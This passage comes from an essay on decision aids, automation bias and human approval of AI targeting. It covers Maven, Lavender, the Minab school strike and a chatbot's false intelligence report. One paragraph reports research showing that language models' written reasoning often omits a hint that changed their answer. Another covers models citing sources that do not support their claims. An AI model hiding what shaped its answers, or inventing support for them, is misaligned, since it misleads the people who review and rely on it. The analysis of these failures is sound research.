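The follow-up work did not fill this gap. Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress decision support system*, tested how easily people could use the revised version. Participants fell short of the target of completing 90% of the tasks and rated ease of use below target, but their satisfaction was high and all of them said they enjoyed working with it. People can evidently like a display they have trouble using, which is a reason for caution about the officers' high ratings in the earlier trial. Participants were asked about six individual parts of the screen, but not about the evidence panel.

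In *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, a book chapter on the same eight-team trial, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) conceded that much work remained on designing such systems and training their users. Johnston and colleagues planned to address training in the programme's last experiment. Eight six-person teams would use the prototype after several hours of instruction, including a course based partly on Cohen's work on critical thinking. Eight other teams would have neither the prototype nor the instruction. An eye tracker would record which parts of the display the tactical action officer looked at during critical moments, a much better measure than an observer's note once a minute.

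In 1998, while refining the procedure, the researchers had also run five teams that used the prototype without the training. They planned to compare these teams' teamwork with that of the two main groups, to help separate the effect of the display from that of the training. The plan describes no scenario in which the machine's assessment is wrong. The prototype and the simulator ran side by side without exchanging data, and role players were to deal with any minor discrepancies between them. Yet a disagreement between two displays is one of the few signs of machine error that an officer can see directly.

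## Whether seeing the evidence helps people catch a machine's error

The Navy's trial could not show whether an evidence display helps officers catch a wrong assessment. Other researchers have deliberately made machines err in experiments with pilots, doctors and paid volunteers. The results are mostly discouraging, though they depend a good deal on what the machine showed.

A machine can show processed data, such as a plot of an aircraft's altitude over the last two minutes. It can show an assessment, such as "hostile". It can give reasons for the assessment, for instance that the aircraft has left the airline route and ignored three warnings. It can also recommend an action, such as another warning or a missile launch. The naval prototype put all four on one screen.

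Evidence displays are meant to help people notice when a machine's assessment is wrong. Testing this directly requires an experiment in which the machine sometimes errs and some participants see its conclusion without the evidence. Few experiments meet both conditions, so most of the research described below tests the claim only indirectly.

### Wrong recommendations and wrong assessments

In one of the oldest experiments, Crocoll and Coury (*Status or Recommendation*, 1990) gave people in a simulated air-defence task either status information about an aircraft or a recommendation. Both kinds of help improved performance when they were correct. When they were wrong, performance suffered least among people who had only the status information.

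Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found something similar in a targeting task (*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, 2007). Eighteen people had to choose which friendly unit should fire at which enemy target. Sometimes the computer only organised information, and sometimes it recommended choices, in three forms that left different amounts for the person to decide. When the computer was right 80% of the time, its mistakes reduced people's accuracy more with all three kinds of recommendation than with information alone. When it was right only 60% of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy both with recommendations and with information alone. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users information, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

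The most realistic of these experiments concerned ice on aircraft. Ice on the wing or the tail can cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other makes things worse. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while after a tail stall he pulls back and raises the flaps. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display showing how to respond, and nine had no aid. The displays were right 70% of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe and controls, so the pilots had some evidence of their own.

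Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% of the time when an aid gave accurate information, and 89% of the time when it gave wrong information. At those rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to a stall in about 39% of encounters (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without an aid, and perhaps more often, since pilots would probably check a more reliable aid less.

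With both displays, pilots given wrong information performed worse than they did without an aid, and the command display reduced performance more. Wrong information also did more harm when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. This makes sense if pilots catch the aid's errors by comparing its information with how the aircraft feels, because a pilot who doesn't know what tail ice feels like can't make that comparison. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Command displays are still useful when a pilot must respond at once, even at the risk of sometimes doing the wrong thing.

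Eighteen experiments that compared more automation with less show the same trade-off over a wider range of tasks. Performance tended to rise with the degree of automation while the machine worked, but to fall with it after the machine broke down and people had to take over. The average rank correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises with another on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.51 and −0.34. In the six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also chose actions, they were 0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that people become much more vulnerable to a breakdown once a machine starts to choose for them.

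That second figure needs care because it seems to rest on only two of the six experiments; the others did not include a complete breakdown. A breakdown is also a different problem from a wrong answer. Operators usually know when their machine has stopped, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had a working computer with a plausible label on the screen. The analysis counted errors people made by following wrong advice under the broader heading of situation awareness, where the correlation was weaker, at −0.29.

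There is fairly good evidence that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong assessment. It is less informative about evidence displays, because the pilots who saw "ice on the tail" were seeing the machine's conclusion, not the measurements behind it. Leaving out the recommendation reduced the harm but did not remove it. The benefit may be smaller in air defence, where the label usually determines the response.

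### Explanations and agreement

AI researchers studying this question showed people the AI's reasons, as highlighted words, marked areas of an image, or short written justifications. Several early studies found that people made better decisions when they saw these explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in those studies the AI alone had been more accurate than people working either alone or with the AI.

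Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time. Anything that makes the person agree with the AI more often, including a meaningless diagram, will tend to raise his accuracy towards 90%, even if he understands none of the AI's explanations. If he always agrees, he will be right 90% of the time but catch none of the AI's errors.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were favourable, and answered questions from the American law school admission test. People working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

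*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), a trial with 457 hospital clinicians, comes closest to a direct test of the claim. The clinicians reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation, which was a chest X-ray with the influential areas highlighted. In some cases the researchers used deliberately biased models, such as one that attributed the illness to pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. These models' explanations highlighted parts of the image that had little to do with the diagnosis, so clinicians could in principle have noticed the bias.

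Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and that difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. But most of the damage persisted even though the highlighting on the screen was in the wrong place. To catch the error, the clinicians would have had to recognize this as a sign of a faulty model and act on it.

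Both studies used AI that is now obsolete, and a current model would make fewer mistakes on the same tasks. How people respond to a wrong answer that comes with a reason has probably changed less, and recent work with experts suggests a similar pattern.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. More than half of the participants had over 15 years' experience. This percentage matters because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Each participant assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI. The display gave the AI's estimate, marked the cells it had detected and showed typical examples to explain its classification. The AI's errors were real. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer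 images, and it did badly on about half of the images in the experiment.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. The result was less favourable for the decision based on the estimate, which is whether at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, an expert changed their estimate to the AI's side of that threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. An aid can thus make people's estimates more accurate on average and still do net harm to decisions near the threshold.

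Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 cases by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. This understates how often the experts gave way when they could have caught an error, because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. But the figure may also be too high, because experts vary a lot on this task and nobody repeated the estimates without the AI, so some of the 38 changes would probably have happened anyway.

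The finding on anchoring has the same problem. In a statistical model, the experts' final estimates depended on their own first estimates with a weight of 0.55 and on the AI's with a weight of 0.44, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as anchoring on the AI. But part of the 0.44 would appear even if the experts had ignored the AI. An expert who looks at an image again is estimating the same true percentage as the AI, so their figures will tend to agree, and a single rough estimate from two weeks earlier cannot account for all of that agreement. Moving halfway towards advice is also often sensible if the adviser is about as good as the person being advised and judged independently.

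The AI influenced the experts less when its estimates were poor, but it still had some influence, so they seem to have partly discounted bad advice. It is unknown whether the marked cells helped them do this, because everyone who saw the AI's estimate also saw the marks. With the AI's help, the experts' confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale, and they relied on the AI more when they felt more confident. More experienced people relied on it less.

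### When a reason lets a person check the answer

Raymond Fok, who worked on the 2020 study, and Daniel Weld proposed a reason for these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps a person catch errors only if it lets them verify the answer. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which rarely shows whether the answer is right. For example, a highlighted patch on an X-ray shows which area the model relied on, but it doesn't make it easier for the doctor to decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

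If a computer names one of a maze's four exits as the right one, a person can check the answer only by solving the maze. If the computer also draws its path, the person can trace it and see whether it goes through a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with such mazes and 731 people. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier than solving. They made little difference in mazes that people could easily solve themselves.

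Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when checking takes too much effort. The pathology experiment fits this account. An expert could have verified the AI's estimate by checking each cell it had marked, but pathologists estimate by eye because counting takes too long.

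Some military judgements can be checked directly, as the maze can. If an AI labels a vehicle in a clear photograph as a missile launcher, an analyst can look for the launch tubes. An officer cannot check a claim about intent, such as "This aircraft is about to attack", in the same way. The usual evidence for such a claim, such as the aircraft's course and radio silence, is compatible with several other explanations.

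The Tornado shootdown shows that accurate evidence may do little to help people catch a machine's error. The Patriot crew could have confirmed the evidence the computer used, that the jet was descending and had not sent an IFF reply, without learning that it was friendly. They needed information the computer had not used, such as the wider picture of friendly traffic. Showing reviewers a machine's inputs exposes mistakes in how it processed them, but when the inputs are incomplete, reviewers also need an outside source.

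### Evidence without a verdict

If seeing a machine's conclusion draws people towards agreement, a designer could leave the conclusion out. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it "evaluative AI". The person names the hypotheses he is considering, and the machine shows evidence for and against each one without making a recommendation. Miller drew on research into how experts make decisions, including Klein's, and thought that recommendations disrupt this process because people have to react to somebody else's conclusion.

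The naval evidence panel was a forerunner of Miller's scheme, except that officers saw the computer's verdict first. In Miller's scheme, an officer would have to begin with his own question, such as whether the aircraft might be in distress. The naval panel also listed what was unknown and what an assessment assumed, which Miller's basic proposal does not. An officer could use those lists to find what the machine's assessment was missing, which the evidence for and against it does not show.

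Few studies have tested this idea, and their settings are very different from a combat information center. *Towards the New XAI* (Le et al., 2024) compared three ways of helping people judge the price of a house: a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and evidence for and against each possible price band. People given the evidence for and against made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They also rejected slightly more of its good advice than people who received recommendations.

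A study of fact-checking gives more modest support. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true. People worked faster with a language model's verdict and explanation than with retrieved passages, and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow the model when it was wrong. They followed its errors less when they instead saw arguments from the model both for and against the claim, but they still did no better than people who read the retrieved passages. Using the passages and the model's explanation together was no better than using the passages alone.

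These results make it plausible that showing people the machine's verdict causes much of the harm. They don't show that a machine can present evidence neutrally. In the house-price experiment, a statistical model set the weight of each piece of evidence, and a flaw in such a model distorts its evidence as well as its recommendations. The approach also takes effort. An officer with 12 contacts and four minutes can't draw up hypotheses about each, so something has to direct his attention, and a ranking of contacts is already a partial verdict. The approach seems better suited to a planned strike, where an analyst has hours to answer a single question.

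### Reasons written by a language model

Older systems computed their explanations from the data or from the model's own workings. A heat map could mislead a doctor, but it still measured something. A language model writes its reasons the way it writes everything else, by producing likely text. The facts it states may be false, or they may be true but have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

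The second problem, which is harder for a reader to detect, is that a model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions and added a hint about the answer to some of them, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

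Current models are much better than those tested, and the percentages will have changed. The experiment still shows why a model's fluent reasons are weak evidence that its answer is right. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a model whether a man's phone records suggest that he is a militia commander, and mentions that a colleague thinks so. The colleague's opinion may lead the model to say yes. Its answer could then cite real calls, and the officer would take the answer as independent support for the colleague's opinion, though the model had only repeated it. The crew of the Vincennes had the same trouble with reports that seemed to confirm one another.

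Invented facts are easier to catch, provided someone checks them. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu and colleagues checked whether the sources that models cited for medical answers supported those answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited source did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The web pages were generally real, so a reader who only checked that the link worked would have missed the problem.

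*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with access to a model's answers. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether they were correct or incorrect. The 2020 study had found the same pattern with much simpler AI. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, though such contradictions will become rarer if models learn to write more consistently.

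A link to raw source data is therefore worth distinguishing from a generated reason. The system under review also produces the reason, so an error in the system can affect both the answer and its justification. A photograph, an intercepted message or a radar recording existed before the model processed it, and the reviewer can compare the answer with it. The link remains useful even if the model chose its answer first and found the source afterwards, because the reviewer wants to know whether the answer is true, not how the model reached it. The model's process matters more to the people who must predict where it will fail next.

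For a link to work in this way, it has to lead to the original record. A link to another model's summary, or to a database entry that an earlier version of the system filled in, only gives the reviewer more machine output. The reviewer also has to be able to understand the record. An officer who does not know the language of an intercept depends on a translation, and if a model made the translation, he is again checking one machine output against another.

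Source links don't show what a model left out. Suppose a model describes a building as a command post and links to three intercepts, but omits a fourth that reports families have moved in. A diligent reviewer could open all three links and find them accurate. To find the fourth, he would have to search the records himself, and the model's answer gave him no reason to do that.

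## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Information missing from a computer's description of a target has already mattered in war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school that military records still listed as a military site. Software helped choose that day's targets, as it had earlier in Gaza, though people formally made the decisions. Accounts of both wars differ on how much the software contributed to the mistakes, and much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

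### The Maven Smart System

In Iran, American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven, the Pentagon's first flagship AI project. According to Kahn and colleagues, it uses computer vision and machine learning and combines data from many sources. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, adds that the data company Palantir built the system, and that in Iran it ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped generate and rank targets.

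Public accounts describe the path from sensor to strike only in outline. A target can start as an object that computer vision detects and labels in a drone or satellite image, or as an entry in a military database, such as a building that an analyst marked as a barracks years earlier. The software combines this with other intelligence and gives officers a ranked list of recommended targets. A commander then approves or rejects the strikes, and may hear from advisers first. In British doctrine, Summers explains, a legal adviser advises on whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser on whether it would be wise, since a lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force that made it.

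Software can misread an image even when the image shows what is there now. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then. A database entry, by contrast, may have been right when the analyst wrote it but wrong by the day of the strike. Better image recognition can catch that error only if someone takes a new image and compares it with the entry.

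Kahn and colleagues, citing 2024 research by Emelia Probasco, write that units such as the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time needed for targeting by a factor of 100. With 20 people, the units roughly matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. The two staff numbers also differ by a factor of 100, so the claimed gain in speed may be the gain in staffing. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. None of these figures measures how often the targets were correct.

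### Lavender

Israel used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. The best-known account of how people reviewed its recommendations comes from the Israeli magazine +972. According to the summary of that account in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices in the early days of the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

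Early reports also said that reviewers spent only seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that this was probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's own rules of engagement. They add no evidence of their own. Their account is a reason to doubt that reviews took only seconds, but it does not show that the reviews were careful.

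The two accounts explain the failure differently. If reviewers had only seconds, more time might have helped them catch mistakes. But much of the outcome was settled before any reviewer saw a name if commanders had already decided how much error to accept.

A system of this kind typically gives each person a score, and someone sets the cutoff for putting a name on the list. Lowering the cutoff lengthens the list by adding less certain names. If one name in ten was wrong on average, the names just above the cutoff were probably wrong more often than that. The earlier rule was to fire only when the probability is greater than A/(A + B). Under that rule, a 90% cutoff means treating killing the wrong person as nine times as bad as sparing a combatant. A list that is 90% correct on average implies a lower cutoff, and so a ratio below nine.

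If the system's cutoff for flagging people as targets is too low, a reviewer who sees only its result cannot correct for that, however long he studies it. He needs a second source that the system did not use, such as a recent intercept or an informant's report. Even if the system has identified the right person, its result does not show who else is in the building.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside or within a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. Iranian state media gave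 a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

The US government has said much less in public. By 12 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official in an NPR story (Michigan Public, 2026). But more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the Pentagon's findings (Associated Press, 2026). Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, and it was still unpublished on 23 October. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials and satellite images.

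These sources agree most closely that the targeting data was out of date. The military believed it was attacking a Guard Corps naval base. The Washington Post (2026) examined satellite images with experts and found that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. So the site's label as a naval base was probably nine or ten years old. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the military also missed a note saying that the site was a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of such old intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

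*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by Zachary Cohen for CNN, reports that databases carried warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes. Two sources said that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which also draws on CNN, places the warnings within the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If the same warning appeared on a great many entries, it would have given commanders little help in choosing which to recheck first. Bloomberg found that specialists in civilian harm, who could have rechecked the site, did not assess it before the strike, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

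Whether AI made the mistake more likely remains unsettled. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dismissed the early speculation about AI. But according to EconoTimes's summary of a later Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Guard Corps facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said that a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

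These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The outdated record and the bypassed warnings were both human failures, so an older process using the same database could have picked the same building. But Maven had cut the time needed to compile target lists from hours to minutes, and American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day. A slower process would probably have produced a shorter list and given people more chances to check a recent image of the site. Automation bias explains only part of what happened, because commanders followed a machine recommendation but disregarded a machine warning.

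Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to Bloomberg's September reporting, which Keating summarises. How much this helps depends on what the software compares the old record with, since rereading the same entry would not reveal a school. Some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to examine, The Decoder reports. This would add a source from outside the military's records, and the play area in Minab had been visible on such a service for about nine years. Public maps contain errors, and an enemy could plant false labels on them, so a mismatch is a reason to look again but not proof. Commanders who bypassed one warning could bypass the next unless the software holds a target back until somebody has checked it.

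### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the answer in the military's usual report format, and the report circulated among commands.

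Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false", though CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the story relies on four unnamed people. Keating adds that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how the error was discovered.

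Readers of the report most needed to know where its claim came from, but the familiar format made a chatbot's inference look like ordinary analysis. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment". The crew of the Vincennes had come to trust the "F-14" tag in much the same way.

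The analyst was best placed to catch the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the intelligence used in the question. Once the report had circulated, readers had to trace the claim back to that intelligence without a common procedure. Military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and according to CNN they have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

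People caught this error, which is some evidence that review can work when there is time for it. The stakes probably helped, because officials have good reason to inspect the evidence before they board a Chinese ship. One building on a list of 1,000 is unlikely to get that much attention. A single success also can't show how often review works, since nobody learns of a near miss when a false report goes unquestioned. The planned boarding was also easier to correct than a missile strike, because the boarding party would have seen the cargo, although a clash might have come first.

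### Self-defence and planned strikes

Captain Rogers had less than four minutes and believed that an aircraft was about to attack his ship. If he was right, many of his crew could have died if he held fire. When the target is a fixed building that threatens nobody at that moment, the loss from holding fire, B, comes mostly from striking later, so the probability needed to justify a strike, A/(A + B), is much closer to 1. Examining a recent satellite image also takes little time, so checking is worthwhile even when a target is very probably genuine. If 99% of the entries on a list of 1,000 were right, ten would still be wrong.

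Speed matters for some targets at the start of a war, because surprise does not last and an enemy moves people and equipment once the bombing begins. The label on the school, however, had been wrong for years before the war, when nobody was under fire. The planners could have examined any one target properly, but they had too many and had to divide their time and staff among them.

Some of the naval findings apply to this slower work. A target record that gives a label without a history hides change, as the altitude readings on the Vincennes did. The naval prototype plotted an aircraft's past positions, and a display for buildings could similarly show images from successive years side by side, with the date someone last confirmed the building's use. In Minab, such a display would have shown the new entrances and then the play area.

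First labels also persist in databases, simply because an entry stays the same until somebody changes it. In the simulator, naval officers who kept their first assessment had to ignore or explain away new data, but a database error can survive without anyone defending it. The naval evidence panel listed assumptions separately from evidence, and the same practice would help here. A reviewer can test the statement "Assumes that the site is still in military use", whereas "Guard Corps facility" looks like a settled fact.

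Other findings apply poorly here. Memory errors like those in the simulator should be less of a problem for planners, who work from written lists of fixed locations. A ship's crew can provoke a revealing reaction from an aircraft, which planners cannot do with a building. The naval prototype's clearest benefit was helping users find important targets sooner, but Maven's users already had plenty of targets and needed help removing the wrong ones. Presenting the available data more clearly might have been enough on the Vincennes, where the sensor data were correct. In Minab the stored label was wrong, so reviewers also needed a newer source.

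Planned strikes have one advantage for learning, because analysts can usually find out afterwards what a missile hit. Kahneman and Klein list good feedback as a condition for skilled intuition. After Minab, little feedback seems to have reached the people choosing targets. According to Zachary Cohen, the first two stages of the damage assessment indicated within a week that the United States had hit the school. But as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. But Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

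## Whether human approval works as a safeguard when time is short

People formally approved the strikes in Gaza and Iran, including the one on the school in Minab. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### In the loop, on the loop and nominal approval

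A person in the loop must approve a machine's proposal before it takes effect, as in the semi-automatic mode of the Patriot missile system. A person on the loop watches while the machine acts and can stop it, as in Patriot's automatic mode. The difference matters most when time runs out before the person has decided, because Patriot then holds its missile in semi-automatic mode but launches it in automatic mode.

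Wood and Rebera point out that neither arrangement ensures that the person can intervene. That person may not understand the system or may be unable to follow every step, and some processes, such as high-frequency trading, are too fast for any human to step in.

Under nominal approval, a person has to consent before the machine acts but does so almost regardless of what it proposes. An organisation can't easily tell this from real review, since both leave a record of consent. A low rejection rate doesn't show that approval is nominal, because a good machine's proposals rarely deserve rejection. A reviewer's activity doesn't show that the review is real, either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI tools, described staying active in an exchange with an AI without necessarily reasoning about its content. The useful measure is the share of wrong proposals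 that the reviewer rejects, and calculating it requires knowing which proposals were wrong.

Sometimes it is safer for a person to stay out of the loop. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the best angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. According to the flight manual, "the pilot should attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. But catapult launches are all much the same, so engineers can test the computer under the conditions it will meet, which nobody can do for a decision aid that has to respond to an enemy's next move.

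### The argument for approval

The claim that a human in the loop protects against machine error rests on five premises:

1. The reviewer sees evidence that is independent of the machine.
2. The reviewer has time to weigh it.
3. The reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones.
4. The reviewer is free to refuse, and willing to.
5. A refusal stops the action.

Approval is a dependable safeguard only when all five conditions hold in the same case. If each held 90% of the time, independently, all five would hold only 59% of the time. In practice the conditions would probably fail together, because a rushed reviewer also consults fewer sources and has less chance to argue. Review that works tolerably on quiet days would then work badly on the busiest ones.

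### Independent evidence

A reviewer often sees only what the machine used, as with the Patriot crew's repeated IFF query and the old database entry in Iran.

People often have information that nobody gave the machine. Wood and Rebera argue that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants yet miss morally important facts that count against attacking them, because no developer can train it on every such fact. A reviewer who notices one of these facts has a reason to reject the attack even though the identification is correct.

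People can also improve accuracy when they work from the same data as the machine, provided that they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. The study pooled diagnoses that people and models had made separately, and a reviewer who starts from the machine's answer loses part of this advantage.

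The loss may not show in the reviewer's accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used signal detection measures to compare displays with and without AI recommendations, and found the same overall performance with both. But people without recommendations kept a cautious threshold for how much evidence they needed, while those who received recommendations changed theirs as they watched the system work. An army that measured only accuracy would not notice that the system was changing how much evidence its reviewers required.

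### Time to weigh the evidence

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on a machine more or less. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task using an automated aid. Under time pressure, they depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rice had reported the same tendency in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008).

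Time pressure helped because people trusted a good aid that they would otherwise have overruled. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), a follow-up experiment, reports that people in the earlier experiment who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Those who were hurried followed the aid and did as well as it did alone, or better. The follow-up found that time pressure helped less when the target was easy to find.

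In 2022 Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in a luggage-screening task that gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people rely on a machine less when time is short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both can be true, since a person may follow an aid less often overall and still accept many of its errors. Rieger and Manzey also varied when the advice arrived. When it came before people's own inspection, time pressure reduced performance with or without the aid, but when it came afterwards, time pressure hurt only the people who had no aid.

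Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether it matters if people see AI advice before or after giving their own answer. Participants solved logic puzzles by applying a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation and explanation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The suggested time was 60 seconds per puzzle, shown on a timer, but participants could take longer.

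In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw the AI's advice before answering agreed with its inferior and wrong answers significantly more often under time pressure (p = 0.008). When hurried, they agreed with such answers more often than people who answered before seeing the advice, but they also worked faster and were about as accurate, presumably because they accepted more of the AI's good answers too. An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase under time pressure. Its participants alternated between timed and untimed periods, and after a timed period they kept working fast even without a time limit. If staff who handle targets behave in the same way, habits from urgent work could persist when there is time for a proper check.

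*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) reports that time pressure can reduce reliance on AI advice. Participants answered spatial problems or estimated counts, then considered the AI's suggestion. They followed it more when they had more time for the final decision, but they tended to keep their first answers.

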